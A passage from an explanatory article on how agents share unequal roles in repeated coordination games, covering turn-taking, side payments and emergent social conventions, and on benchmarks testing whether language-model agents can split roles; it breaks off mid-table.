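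Suppose two agents play the splitting game for 100 rounds, never clash, and earn 400 between them. The table compares four ways of deciding who takes job A.

| Who takes job A | Agent 1's total | Agent 2's total | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 in every round | 300 | 100 | 200 |
| The winner of one coin flip, in every round | 300 or 100 | 100 or 300 | 200 |
| The winner of a fresh coin flip each round | 200 on average | 200 on average | 16 |
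| Each agent in turn | 200 | 200 | 0 |

With a fresh flip each round, an agent earns 3 or 1 with equal probability, so its payoff has a standard deviation of 1. Over 100 independent rounds, the standard deviation of its total is √100 × 1 = 10, and the total falls between 180 and 220 about 96% of the time. Over 10,000 rounds, the standard deviation grows to 100, but that is only 0.5% of the expected total of 20,000.

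A single flip at the start also gives each agent 200 on average, but with a standard deviation of 100. Both agents have the same chance of the better job, yet one ends up with three times as much as the other. This is fair if fairness means equal chances, but not if it means equal results.

Alternating roles closes the gap between two agents' average pay, but it makes each agent's pay vary from round to round. With fixed roles, each agent earns the same amount every round, but the gap is as large as it can be. If the agents alternate, each earns 3 in half of the rounds and 1 in the other half. An agent that needs at least 2 per round to keep running would fall short whenever it earned 1, unless it could save from the rounds in which it earned 3.

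### Choosing an objective

Alternation requires a task that repeats. If the agents do the task only once, they could instead each do half of both jobs. Handovers take some time, so each agent gets 1.8 under this plan. Whether this is better than the ordinary split depends on what the designer wants to maximize.

| Plan | Sum | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| One takes A and the other takes B (3, 1) | 4 | 1 | 3 |
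| Each does half of both jobs (1.8, 1.8) | 3.6 | 1.8 | 3.24 |
| Alternation, average per round (2, 2) | 4 | 2 | 4 |

The ordinary split gives a higher sum of payoffs, while the shared jobs give a higher minimum and a higher product. Maximising the minimum is the most extreme of these objectives, since it would mean choosing payoffs of 1.01 each over payoffs of 3 and 1. Maximising the product would mean choosing equal payoffs over 3 and 1 only if each agent got more than √3, or about 1.73.

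The product of the payoffs comes from John Nash's work on bargaining, and it depends on which payoff counts as zero. If both agents also received a fixed 10, the product would be 13 × 11 = 143 for the ordinary split and 11.8 × 11.8 ≈ 139 for the shared jobs, so the ordinary split would now rank higher. Nash therefore measured each party's payoff from what that party would get if they failed to agree.

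If the task repeats, taking turns does at least as well as either alternative on all three objectives. But the designer has to apply the objective to the agents' totals over time. A program that maximized the minimum payoff in each round separately would always give each agent 1.8, and the team would earn 360 over 100 rounds instead of 400.

### Who goes first

Agents that alternate still have to decide who takes job A first. The order matters if they value early rounds more than later ones, or if the game might end soon. Suppose they value each round at 90% of the one before and play indefinitely. Alternation is then worth 20.5 to the agent that starts on A and 19.5 to its partner. With permanent roles, the figures would be 30 and 10.

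Alternation reduces the advantage of going first from 20 to about 1, which gives the agents much less reason to compete for it. *Breaking the Symmetry* (Bhaskar, 1997) analyses this effect in games where identical players choose at random until their choices differ. In the simplest case, they play twice, and if their choices differ in the first round, they either keep their roles in the second or swap them.

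Applied to the splitting game, with both rounds counting equally, the argument gives these results:

| After a split in round one | Probability of taking A in round one | Probability of a split in round one | Expected total over two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the same roles | 81% | 31% | 3.5 |
| Swap roles | 50% | 50% | 4.75 |

Once the two agents have chosen different jobs, each earns 4 if they will later swap, whichever job it gets first. With swapping, neither has a reason to insist on A, so each can choose by tossing a fair coin. If they will keep their jobs, the agent with A earns 6 and the other earns 2, so both choose A too often.

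Sharing the worse role therefore raises the total and divides it more equally. *Egalitarianism and efficiency in repeated symmetric games* (Bhaskar, 2000) states more generally that when identical players disagree about who should get the better role, their efficient symmetric equilibria must be egalitarian. The result doesn't apply to agents that already have distinct numbers, since they can earn the full 400 with fixed roles.

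Unequal pay also helps answer Goyal and Janssen's objection that players can't deduce whether to repeat a successful pair of actions or swap. If both jobs pay the same, repeating and swapping are equally good. If the jobs pay differently, swapping is better in the two-round game, so players who look for the best plan can both find it. With more rounds, the difficulty may return. Over 100 rounds that count equally, for example, the players could alternate every round or swap once halfway through, and either plan would give them equal totals.

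Impatient agents may need a different pattern. If each round counts half as much as the one before, both agents earn the same total when the one that gets A first takes B in every later round. That agent earns 3 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4, and its partner earns 1 + 3/2 + 3/4 + … = 4. More patient agents can keep a running total of what each has earned and give A to whoever is behind.

### Why an agent accepts its bad turn

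Lau and Mui (2011), in *Using turn taking to achieve intertemporal cooperation and symmetry*, study a simpler rule that identical agents can follow without talking:

1. Choose at random until the two actions differ.
2. From then on, do what your partner did in the previous round.
3. If anyone breaks the pattern, go back to step 1.

Chance decides who gets the first good turn. Step 3 matters even when both agents mean well, because if one makes a mistake and both take B, copying each other would keep them on B forever.

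In the splitting game, when each round is worth 90% of the one before, agents following this rule start by taking A 57% of the time and need about two rounds to split. Each expects a total of about 18 out of a possible 20. With permanent jobs, they need eleven rounds to split, and each expects about 10.

If an agent takes A again when it is its turn to take B, it earns 0 instead of 1, because its partner is also taking A that round, and the pair has to start again from step 1. Refusing to take B lowers the agent's payoff immediately as well as later, so the rule works however impatient the agents are.

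Refusing the bad role is more tempting when a clash gives a higher payoff than accepting it. Lau and Mui describe two fishers who choose between a good spot and a bad one, and share the catch equally if they choose the same spot. Suppose the good spot is worth 6 and the bad one 2. A fisher who refuses the bad spot gets half of the good one, or 3, and so gains 1 today. If this ends the alternation and both go to the good spot from then on, the fisher gets 3 tomorrow instead of 6. Refusing therefore leaves the fisher worse off only if tomorrow counts for more than a third as much as today.

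In general, write *h* for the pay of the good role, *l* for the bad role and *t* for what each gets if both insist on the good one. When *t* is greater than *l*, the rule is an equilibrium only if each round counts for more than

(*t* − *l*)/(*h* − *t*)

of the one before. A known final round would also cause trouble for the fishers. Whoever had the bad spot on the last day would refuse it, so nobody would have a reason to accept it the day before, and so on back to the start. The splitting game doesn't unravel like this, because taking B is the best response to a partner on A even in the last round.

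A wider gap between the two roles' payoffs usually makes players more aggressive at the start and delays the first round in which they act differently. Lau and Mui found an exception in some versions of Chicken. When a crash is very harmful, both drivers yield too often, so a bigger reward for daring can bring each driver's chance of yielding closer to one half and help them act differently sooner.

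### How people share unequal roles

People often come up with turn-taking on their own. Lau and Mui cite fishers in Turkey who take turns at fishing spots, and farmers in Spain and the Philippines who take turns using irrigation water. In laboratory games where the two players' favourite outcomes are equally good, Kuzmics and colleagues found turn-taking in more than 80% of cases, as reported by Romero and Zhang (2018) in *Normative conflict and history dependence in repeated coordination games*.

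Romero and Zhang asked what happens when taking equal turns doesn't give players equal earnings. They had 144 students play repeated games in pairs, with 67 to 142 rounds per game. In each round, a player could earn something only if one insisted and the other conceded. If player 2 was the one who insisted, player 2 earned 10 and player 1 earned nothing. If player 1 was the one who insisted, player 1 earned between 10 and 50, depending on the game, and player 2 earned nothing. If both insisted or both conceded, each lost 1.

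When player 1's favourite pays 20, three reasonable rules give different answers.

| Rule | Who insists | Player 1's average | Player 2's average | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total | Always player 1 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Equal turns | Each in turn | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| Equal pay | Player 1 once, then player 2 twice | 6.7 | 6.7 | 13.3 |

In the unequal games, only 46% of pairs settled on one of these rules. Equal turns was the rule for 23% of all pairs, equal pay for 18% and the highest total for 5%. In a survey after the experiment, nobody mentioned the highest total as a goal.

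Players tended to favour the rule that suited them. Players whose favourite outcome was worth more leaned towards equal turns, and their partners leaned towards equal pay. In one match, player 1 kept alternating while player 2 held out for equal pay, and they clashed so often that each averaged 4.5, less than they would have earned under either rule.

Earlier experience also affected how pairs shared the better role. Some groups began with equal favourites, so that taking equal turns also equalized pay, and moved gradually to unequal ones. In the unequal games, 34% of their pairs took equal turns and 14% equalized pay. Among groups that began with the most unequal game, 12% of pairs took equal turns and 22% equalized pay. A team that learns to alternate while its roles are equally good may therefore keep alternating after the roles change, whether or not that is still the best rule.

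*The pizza night game* (Isoni, Sugden and Zheng, 2020) tests whether people fail to coordinate because they dislike unequal pay, by separating inequality from conflict of interest. It is named after a story about a couple choosing between two pizzerias. The wife will enjoy the meal more than the husband wherever they go, but neither prefers one restaurant to the other, so their payoffs are unequal without any conflict of interest.

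The experiment used a splitting game in which 200 people saw two discs on a table and each secretly claimed one. If two players claimed different discs, each earned what their own disc was worth to them; otherwise they earned nothing. Often each player was closer to a different disc, which suggested the rule "take the one near you". The table gives the estimated chance that two randomly matched players claimed different discs.

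| What the discs were worth | With a nearer disc | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| The same to both players | 80% | 46% |
| More to one player, whichever disc they took | 73% | 44% |
| One disc worth more than the other to both players | 51% | 38% |

Success fell only slightly when inequality was unavoidable, even if one player stood to earn £17 and the other £4. It fell far more when one disc was better and both players wanted it.

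Players sometimes clashed over the less valuable disc, so greed wasn't always the problem. When the discs were worth £10 and £11 and neither was closer, only 21% of players claimed the £11 disc. Most seem to have expected their partner to take it. When the discs were worth £4 and £17, 73% claimed the £17 disc and they clashed over that instead. Players would have done better in both cases by tossing a coin.

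For a team that includes people, this suggests either setting up the work so that one member has to take the worse role, as when only one robot has the right tool, or deciding who takes it before work starts.

### Paying the agent with the worse role

People can't take turns in some roles. A post on the forum LessWrong, *battle of the sexes how to solve any solvable dispute*, gives the example of a couple deciding where to live when their careers are in different cities. In such cases, the person who gets the better outcome can compensate the other.

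In the splitting game, if the agent on A always pays 1 to the agent on B, each earns 2. Self-interested agents then have no reason to prefer A, which makes it easier for them to split up. They can toss fair coins and earn an average total of 2, instead of the 1.5 they earn in the mixed equilibrium.

This calculation assumes that the agents can't refuse to pay. Aoyagi, Nishimura and Okano (2021), in *Voluntary redistribution mechanism in asymmetric coordination games*, tested voluntary payments. Their 124 participants played matching games in which one outcome gave each player 100 and another gave a higher total, split unequally. In one version the unequal outcome paid 320 to player 1 and 80 to player 2, so player 2 had to give up 20 to reach the higher total. After seeing the result, either player could give some of their earnings to the other.

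Across the games where player 2 had to make a sacrifice, player 1 gave something 44% of the time. A purely selfish player would never give anything, and a partner who knew this would ignore the possibility of receiving something.

| Games where player 2 had to make a sacrifice | Without payments | With payments |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs that reached the highest total | 48% | 70% |
| Pairs that failed to match | 45% | 27% |
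| Average total earnings | 302 | 340 |

In the version with payoffs of 320 and 80, the average gift after a pair reached the highest total was about 28, which left player 2 better off than with the equal outcome. Gifts were less common, at 31%, in games where player 2 also preferred the unequal outcome and so had made no sacrifice. Aoyagi and colleagues conclude that player 1 was repaying a favour.

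Every participant played the rounds without payments first, so practice may explain part of the improvement. If software agents pursue their own payoffs, the designer should make the payment automatic, because the agents can't be relied on to pay out of gratitude.

### Do language models take turns?

Early language models were bad at sharing roles. In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023) had models play ten rounds of the battle of the sexes against each other and against simple programs. One program alternated between the two options, as people often do, starting with its opponent's favourite. GPT-4 kept choosing its own favourite anyway.

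Insisting on its preferred option was unfair, and it also lowered GPT-4's own score. If a player earns 10 for matching on its preferred option and 7 for matching on the other, always insisting against an alternating partner produces a match in five of ten rounds, for a total of 50. Following the partner's pattern would earn 85.

GPT-4 could predict the program's next move but didn't use the prediction when choosing its own. It coordinated better when the researchers asked it to predict the other player's move before choosing. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls this technique Social Chain-of-Thought prompting, and interprets the original failure as a model understanding its opponent but not acting on that understanding.

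Later models varied widely. In *FAIRGAME* (2025), pairs of Claude 3.5 Sonnet coordinated almost perfectly by the end of a repeated battle of the sexes, GPT-4o coordinated moderately well, and Llama 3.1 405B mostly failed. But the test measured only whether the players matched, so a pair could score perfectly by choosing the same player's favourite every time, which always leaves the other player with the worse role.

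There seems to be no published test of whether the models of late 2026 alternate without being told to. The closest recent evidence comes from a different game, in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or defect. In a case study in *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026), two agents that could not send messages cooperated until one defected in round 6 to see what would happen. Each then copied the other's last move, so one returned to cooperation just as the other retaliated. By round 20 both had given up, and they defected until the end. When the agents could send messages, they also fell into mutual defection, but they agreed to stop and were cooperating again two rounds later.

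Agents that alternate by copying each other could lose their place in the same way. It is safer to give them a shared round number and a rule such as "agent 1 takes A in odd rounds", so that they don't have to infer whose turn it is from what happened last. With *n* agents and *n* jobs, each agent can move to the next job after every round, so that everyone has done every job once after *n* rounds.

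### How categories make inequality last

Taking turns works when the same agents meet repeatedly. In a large population, people often have to divide roles with someone they will never meet again, and any visible difference between them can decide who takes which role. In *The Origins of Unfairness* (2019), O'Connor argues that social categories such as gender can serve this purpose, and that lasting inequality results.

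In the model, members of a population play a game like the splitting game in random pairs and copy strategies that have been earning well. If players can't tell each other apart, the population settles at the mixed equilibrium, where everyone averages 0.75.

Suppose a population has two equal groups, red and blue, whose members can see each other's colour and copy only their own group. When a red player meets a blue one, they can use the colours to choose different jobs. By chance, slightly more red players might take A against blue players at first. Blue players then do better by taking B, which makes A a better choice for red players. This continues until the red player takes A and the blue player takes B in every mixed pair.

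| | Red player's average | Blue player's average |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can see colours | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Pairs of the same colour | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Mixed pairs | 3 | 1 |
| All pairs, half of them mixed | 1.88 | 0.88 |

Red players gain much more than blue players, but both earn more than they did before. A blue player who insists on A against a red one gets nothing, so no individual can gain by breaking the convention. Nobody in the model is prejudiced, and the groups have the same abilities and preferences. If people also spend years learning the skills for their usual role, swapping later becomes harder.

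An unequal split might still be fair if the group that gets more also did more work. *Inequality and inequity in the emergence of conventions* (Cochran and O'Connor, 2019) extends the model to cover this case. Two players first decide how much to contribute to a joint project, and then how much of the product to demand. A player who shirks keeps free time worth 6, one who works keeps 5 and one who toils keeps 4. The project succeeds if both work, or if one toils, and it produces 10. Each player demands 4, 5 or 6 of the product, and if the demands add up to more than 10, neither player gets anything from the project.

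The game has nine efficient equilibria, of five kinds.

| Contributions | Shares of the product | Total payoffs | Does reward match work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both work | 5 and 5 | 10 and 10 | Yes |
| One shirks, one toils | 4 and 6 | 10 and 10 | Yes |
| Both work | 4 and 6 | 9 and 11 | No |
| One shirks, one toils | 5 and 5 | 11 and 9 | No |
| One shirks, one toils | 6 and 4 | 12 and 8 | No |

In most versions of the model, groups reached inequitable outcomes more often than equitable ones. Letting players adjust their demands to how much work their partner had done made little difference.

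Reviewers of O'Connor's book accept that inequality could arise this way but question how much it explains. One objection is to the claim that gender exists in order to divide labour. Splitting people into two equal groups helps only when members of different groups meet, which happens in half of random meetings. Three equal groups would help in two thirds, and a rule such as "the taller person takes A" would work in nearly all. If gender categories existed for efficiency, one might expect more than two. Gender may have become the usual way of dividing work because people already paid attention to sex.

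Another objection is that O'Connor's result about minorities depends on the payoffs. O'Connor shows that a small group can end up worse off because its members meet the majority more often than the majority meets them. They learn faster how to deal with the other group, and may settle for low demands before the majority has adapted. But with slightly different payoffs, learning faster is an advantage. Reviewers also argue that power, violence and history are more plausible causes of most real inequality, and one worries that the model makes oppression look like nobody's fault. O'Connor includes differences in power in other versions of the model, and presents the simplest versions as showing how little it takes for inequality to arise.

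### Agents for different users and agents for one owner

O'Connor's model fits some software better than it fits people. Suppose two firms' booking agents often compete for the same appointments, and each firm retrains its agents on whatever has worked. If the first firm's agents happen to insist on the better times more often at the start, the second firm's agents will learn to concede. Both firms' customers get more appointments than they would if the agents kept clashing, but the second firm's customers always get the worse times. A fixed tie-breaking rule such as "the lower number takes A" has the same effect if one firm has all the low numbers because it registered its agents earlier.

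Nobody would notice this from a single booking, since someone has to get the worse time under any rule. An auditor would need to compare what each firm's customers receive over many bookings. The agents could simply draw fresh random numbers for each booking, or use a shared record to give priority to whoever lost out last time. Firms can also agree to change their rules or compensate each other, which is much harder for social groups whose conventions no one designed.

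When all the agents serve one owner, the gap between their payoffs usually doesn't matter. The owner receives both the 3 and the 1, so the owner should maximize the sum. Giving each agent half of both jobs would lose 0.4 per round, and the equality would benefit nobody. If the agents are learning, the owner can reward each with the team's total so that none has a reason to compete for job A.

The owner may still want to rotate roles because one job may wear out a robot's motor or drain its battery faster. Each agent may also serve a different customer, in which case fairness matters again, because a person is worse off when their agent has the worse role.

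Rotation lowers the team's payoff if an agent needs time to take over a job. Suppose each swap lowers it by 1. The table shows the trade-off over 100 rounds, with each agent spending the same number of rounds on A.

| How often the agents swap | Number of swaps | Team's total | Largest gap along the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every round | 99 | 301 | 2 |
| Every ten rounds | 9 | 391 | 20 |
| Once, halfway through | 1 | 399 | 100 |

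Swapping roles every ten rounds avoids most of the losses from swapping and keeps the gap between the agents small. A single swap loses slightly less, but if the work stops after 50 rounds, one agent will have had the better role the whole time.

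## Testing whether language-model agents can split roles

A numbering rule or a rota works only if the agents follow it, and language models vary in whether they use a difference between them. A designer therefore has to test the agents themselves. A good test has five steps:

1. Give the agents one task where they have to match and a similar one where they have to differ, and score the two separately.
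2. List every difference between the agents' inputs, including what each knows about its partner, and run the test once with no differences at all.
3. Compare the results with what identical agents would achieve by choosing at random.
4. Change the names of the actions and the order in which the agents see them.
5. Pair each agent with a copy of itself (self-play) and then with agents developed separately (cross-play).

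### Separate scores for matching and splitting

Sinishaw and colleagues tested 13 language models on one-shot games, in about 53,000 plays. In the two-player games, two copies of a model saw the payoff table and knew that they were copies, but couldn't communicate. Each copy stated the probability with which it would choose each action. The score *s* compares *a*, the expected total payoff of the pair, with three other totals from the same game:

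*s* = (*a* − *N*)/(*O* − *N*) if *a* is at least *N*

*s* = (*a* − *N*)/(*N* − *W*) if *a* is less than *N*

*O* is the highest total in the payoff table and *W* the lowest. *N* is the total in the worst symmetric equilibrium, in which both players use the same strategy. A score of 1 is the best possible result, 0 matches this equilibrium and −1 is the worst possible.

Suppose a model always takes job A. In the matching game, where *N* is 2, two copies earn 4 and score 1. In the splitting game, where *N* is 1.5, they earn nothing and score −1. The model gets a perfect score for matching without considering its partner, and its average score of 0 looks like competent equilibrium play.

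Several open models came close to this pattern. Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 4B all scored below −0.5 in anti-coordination games but above zero in coordination games. The two company-hosted models did much better. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 1.00 in five of the seven types of game, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86 in four, including anti-coordination. Among the open models, which had 1 to 14 billion parameters, larger ones did not consistently beat smaller ones.

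Chicken is a poor test of role splitting under this formula. With the usual payoffs, the drivers' total is highest when both yield, so two copies of a model can score well by doing the same thing. Gemma 3 12B scored 0.76 in Chicken despite failing at anti-coordination.

Success in pairs may not carry over to larger groups. Sinishaw and colleagues also had the open models play games between two teams of two or three agents each. In a congestion game with two actions, DeepSeek-R1 14B scored 0.51, but at least eight of the eleven models scored below 0. With three actions, almost every model scored below 0 in almost every type of game. The researchers left out the two hosted models because of cost, so it is unknown whether those models would also succeed in teams.

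### What could tell two copies apart

Two copies with identical inputs can't average an *s* above 0 in a two-action anti-coordination game where both splits have the same payoff. Suppose the pair gets 1 in total if they differ and 0 if they match. In the symmetric equilibrium, each copy chooses each action with probability 1/2, so *N* is 1/2. If the copies differ with probability *x*, the formula gives *s* = 2*x* − 1.

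A model may state a different probability for action A each time it runs. If its average probability is *m*, two copies running independently on the same input choose different actions with an average probability of 2*m*(1 − *m*). This is never more than 1/2, so the average score is never more than 0. A score of −0.5 means the copies choose different actions only a quarter of the time.

Unequal payoffs raise the ceiling slightly. In the splitting game, two agents that toss fair coins earn 2 on average, which gives a score of (2 − 1.5)/(4 − 1.5) = 0.2.

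Gemini averaged 0.89 over the two-action games, which is hard to reconcile with this ceiling. No score can exceed 1, so if the seven types of game count equally, Gemini must have scored at least about 0.2 on each. Something probably distinguished its copies from one another.

A player number is the most likely thing to have told the two copies apart. According to Sinishaw and colleagues, each trial queried them "as Players 1 and 2". If the prompt included the number, a copy could follow a rule such as "player 1 takes the first action". The payoff table could also have distinguished them, because one player chooses the row and the other the column. Yet the paper attributes the open models' failures to the lack of any player index. It doesn't print the prompts, so readers can't check whether they contained either cue.

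A designer can check for such clues by sending both copies exactly the same text. If they still average clearly above the ceiling over many trials, the test differs between the copies in some way the designer has overlooked.

In games with many actions, copies can score well by choosing at random. Suppose there are ten actions, any two different actions pay the same, and each copy names one action at random. The copies differ 90% of the time. They score 1 when they differ and −1 when they match, so they average 0.8. If each copy instead stated a probability of 1/10 for every action, the same formula would give 0. The two results differ because the researchers score each trial before averaging. Averaging the payoffs first and then calculating the score would be safer.

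### Eight targets in ten steps

Yuan and colleagues built DivvyBench, a test in which two agents must split up for some targets and work together on others. The agents have ten steps to take eight targets, such as coloured balls on a table. In each step they choose at the same time, without communicating. An agent gets a light target if it reaches for it alone, but if both reach for it, neither gets it. Both agents must reach for a heavy target at the same time to take it.

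Episodes with eight light targets test splitting, episodes with eight heavy targets test matching, and episodes with four of each test whether the agents can switch between the two. An episode succeeds only if the agents take every target. Perfect agents would need four steps for the light targets, eight for the heavy ones and six for the mixture.

Both agents ran Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a fairly small open model, with its extended thinking mode switched off. The prompt called one of them the leader and the other the follower, and told them that they reasoned in exactly the same way. Yuan and colleagues then compared several sets of instructions, running 150 episodes of each kind:

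- Plain reasoning asked for the single most useful action.
- The focal-point instructions asked for the option that stands out. They came from *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026), which compared more than 20 models on tasks such as matching without communication.
- The anti-convention instructions, from Hayler and colleagues, told agents to reject any action that relied on an arbitrary convention.
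- The prediction instructions asked each agent to predict its partner's choice and respond to it.
- The researchers' own method, Theory of Scene, asked each agent to work out a division of labour from the targets and its role.

The last row of the table is a calculation for comparison. It assumes that both agents take the first heavy target on the list while any remain, then choose light ones at random.

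| Instructions | Splitting | Matching | Both kinds | Wasted steps when splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reasoning | 40.7% | 96.7% | 56.7% | 48.7% |
| Focal point | 47.3% | 42.0% | 50.0% | 45.4% |
| Anti-convention | 57.3% | 66.7% | 36.0% | 31.8% |
| Prediction | 72.7% | 86.7% | 54.0% | 35.6% |
| Theory of Scene | 99.3% | 100% | 99.3% | 15.4% |
| First heavy target, random light one | 98% | 100% | 95% | 24% |

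Identical agents have at most a 27% chance of taking eight light targets in four steps, but with ten steps they can fail six times and still finish. If they choose at random from the remaining targets, they finish within ten steps 98% of the time.

Plain reasoning and prediction are therefore much worse than choosing at random for splitting roles. Theory of Scene succeeds about as often as random choice but wastes fewer steps. A stricter time limit would show this advantage better, because random agents would succeed only 56% of the time with five steps.

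For this reason, a test should compare language models with simple random programs. *LoopBench* (2025) uses four, including one in which only agents that clash choose again. The agents are arranged in rings of 3, 5 or 11, and each has to choose a different colour from its neighbours. With two colours, at least one pair of neighbours in an odd ring will always clash, so the test also has to measure agents against the best possible result instead of a perfect one.

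### Why predicting a copy fails

Suppose only a red and a blue light ball remain. If each agent predicts that its partner will take the red one, both reach for the blue one and clash. If each then expects its partner to choose blue again, both switch to red and clash again. Each agent responds sensibly to its prediction, but the prediction is wrong because its partner does the same.

Yuan and colleagues found that in the first step, agents correctly predicted their partner's choice 92% of the time when the two had to match, but only 34% of the time when they had to differ. In later steps of the task where they had to differ, accuracy was 31%, so seeing the partner's earlier choices didn't help.

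Predicting a partner's choice can also interfere with matching. If several heavy balls stand out equally, the agents may make different guesses about which one their partner will choose. Plain reasoning avoids this problem because both copies usually pick the same ball without thinking about each other.

Having only one agent predict can help pairs split roles if that agent is the follower. When Yuan and colleagues gave the leader plain-reasoning instructions and the follower prediction instructions, the pair succeeded in 97.3% of splitting episodes. Swapping the instructions reduced success to 74.0%, about the same as when both agents predicted (72.7%). In matching episodes, the original arrangement succeeded 88.7% of the time and the swapped one 94.7%. On this evidence, a designer could tell the leader to choose without considering its partner and the follower to adapt.

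### What made Theory of Scene work

Before acting, an agent using Theory of Scene decides whether the agents share the same work or already have separate parts, and then what each target requires. If a target needs everyone, all agents take the first such target in a shared order. If only one agent can use a target, they divide the targets by role in the same order. If the work has stages, each agent does the stage for its role.

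These instructions already contain most of the solution, though the agents still have to settle some details, such as which share belongs to the leader. The high scores show that the model can recognise which kind of task it faces and apply a suitable rule, but not that it would invent the rule itself.

Yuan and colleagues removed or changed one part at a time:

| Version | Splitting | Matching | Both kinds |
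|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 99.3% | 100% | 99.3% |
| No question about what each target requires | 83.3% | 76.0% | 18.0% |
| No question about who owns the work | 97.3% | 100% | 99.3% |
| No view of the partner's past actions | 98.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Identical descriptions instead of leader and follower | 12.7% | 100% | 28.0% |
| Prediction, with both questions added | 88.7% | 68.7% | 78.7% |

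The two parts that matter most on DivvyBench are asking what each target requires, especially when an episode contains both kinds of target, and having some difference between the agents when they need to split. The question about ownership had little effect here, but in another test, where agents shared a limited resource, removing it shortened the resource's average life from 85% to 58% of the game.

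Adding the same questions to the prediction method improved splitting but made matching worse. The agents still acted on their predictions, and two agents could make different predictions even after agreeing on an order.

The wording of the labels also mattered. At temperature 0, which removes nearly all randomness, agents with identical descriptions succeeded in 0.7% of splitting episodes. Labeling them A0 and A1 raised this to 92.7%, and labeling them leader and follower raised it to 100%. Either pair of labels is enough to tell two agents apart, but "leader" and "follower" also suggest who should go first.

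Raising the temperature didn't make up for the lack of labels. Even at temperature 1, agents with identical descriptions succeeded only 11.3% of the time, because the model's randomness didn't spread their choices evenly enough. Agents choosing evenly at random would succeed 98% of the time, so Yuan and colleagues' conclusion that randomness can't substitute for a difference between agents is too broad.

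### Changing names and order

A model may respond to the name of an action more than to its payoff. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) tested this with copies of four models playing the prisoner's dilemma. The larger models cooperated nearly every time when the actions were called "Cooperate" and "Defect", even when the payoffs changed. When the researchers renamed the actions "Circle" and "Square", all four models mixed the two actions erratically. A test that uses familiar names may therefore measure what a model associates with the words.

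Swapping the payoffs between actions can reveal whether agents favour an action's name or position. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* includes two versions of the battle of the sexes. Option A favours player 1 in the first version and player 2 in the second. If both players choose A in both versions, they are probably responding to the label or its place in the list.

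Sinishaw and colleagues rotated the action labels between trials so that each action appeared in different positions. This catches some biases, but if both copies see the same order, a model that always picks the first option will still match its copy under every rotation. If the copies see different orders, the same habit may lead them to choose different actions, because the order itself breaks the symmetry. The open models' very low anti-coordination scores suggest that both copies saw the same order.

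Yuan and colleagues measured this effect directly by reversing the order of one agent's list of targets. They warned both agents in the prompt that their lists might differ.

| Instructions | Splitting, same order | Splitting, one list reversed | Matching, same order | Matching, one list reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reasoning | 40.7% | 94.7% | 96.7% | 0% |
| Prediction | 72.7% | 85.3% | 86.7% | 1.3% |
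| Theory of Scene | 99.3% | 99.3% | 100% | 93.3% |

Agents with plain reasoning mostly took a target near the top of their own list, so reversing one list made them look good at splitting instead of matching. Agents using Theory of Scene were less affected because they often sorted the targets by name when they couldn't rely on the list. Their success rate still fell from 99.3% to 83.3% with both kinds of target.

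A designer should run the test with information in the same order for every agent, and again with a different order for each. The first version shows what the agents do without help from the layout. The second is closer to how agents in many real teams receive information.

### Different models and larger teams

Using two different models does not reliably help agents split roles. Yuan and colleagues replaced one of two Qwen agents with Gemma-4-26B, a model from another company. With plain reasoning, success at splitting rose only from 40.7% to 53.3%. With prediction, average success over the three kinds of episode rose from 71.1% to 83.8%. When the replacement was a smaller Qwen model instead, that average was only 66.2%.

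Theory of Scene had success rates of at least 96.7% with both replacements, but both agents still had the same instructions. When one agent used Theory of Scene and the other used plain reasoning, the pair still completed every splitting episode but wasted 36% of their steps, compared with 15% when both used Theory of Scene. The ten-step limit left enough room for the extra wasted steps, so they did not lower the success rate.

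The researchers also increased the team from two agents to as many as five. Matching became harder for the other methods, because a step fails if even one agent chooses a different heavy target. If each of *N* agents independently chooses the right target with probability *p*, they all do so with probability *p*ᴺ. When *p* is 0.9, this is 81% for two agents but only 59% for five. Theory of Scene remained nearly perfect at every team size.

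GovSim is a simulation in which agents privately harvest from a shared stock of up to 100 units. What remains doubles before the next round, up to that limit, so a group of five can take 50 units a round indefinitely, or ten each. Agents using Theory of Scene had the same instructions for dividing the work as before, and their stock lasted for 85% of the 12 rounds on average, compared with 32% for agents using the prediction method.

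With 100 agents, an equal share is half a unit, but agents can take only whole units. To preserve the stock, the group has to split into two roles, with 50 agents taking one unit each and the other 50 taking nothing. At 50 agents, Theory of Scene already sustained the stock for only a little more than half of the game, although nearly all the other methods had collapsed by then.

Prediction also becomes impractical in large groups. In one version, an agent in a group of 100 tried to predict the actions of 92 others by name. Nearly half of its decisions were lost because its answers ran too long or the software couldn't read them.

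Agents can also fail on long tasks. In one GovSim scenario, half of the Theory of Scene groups had lost their stock by round 12. The agents usually divided the sustainable 50 units correctly, but in a single round they divided the whole stock instead. A mistake in DivvyBench wastes one step, but this one ends the game. Tests should run for as long as the intended task and allow mistakes that the agents can't undo.

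### Partners developed separately

In all these tests, the agents shared either a model or a set of instructions. Hayler and colleagues used nine small tasks to examine what happens without such agreement. In one task, the narrow tunnel, two agents start at opposite ends and have to swap places. The middle has room for only one, so one agent must wait while the other passes. If both try to enter, neither moves. The agents lose 1 point for each turn they take.

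The researchers asked five models to write programs for both agents, and told them the programs would have to work with independently written partners. The models were Grok 4.1 Fast, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2. In one run, Claude wrote that the agent moving right should wait, while GPT-5.2 wrote that it should go first.

Each program works when it controls both agents, but the two programs fail when paired with each other. If Claude's program controls the agent moving right and GPT-5.2's controls the other, both agents wait. If the programs swap agents, both agents try to enter the narrow section.

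Programs written by the same model can also fail to coordinate with each other, and testing each program only with itself would not reveal this. Each of Claude's programs scored −5 when it controlled both agents, matching the best score in the test. When the researchers paired programs that Claude had written on separate occasions, the average score fell to −68, and two thirds of the pairings failed.

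The table gives average scores for three of the nine tasks. Higher scores are better.

| Task | A program with itself | With another program by the same model | With a program by another model |
|---|---|---|---|
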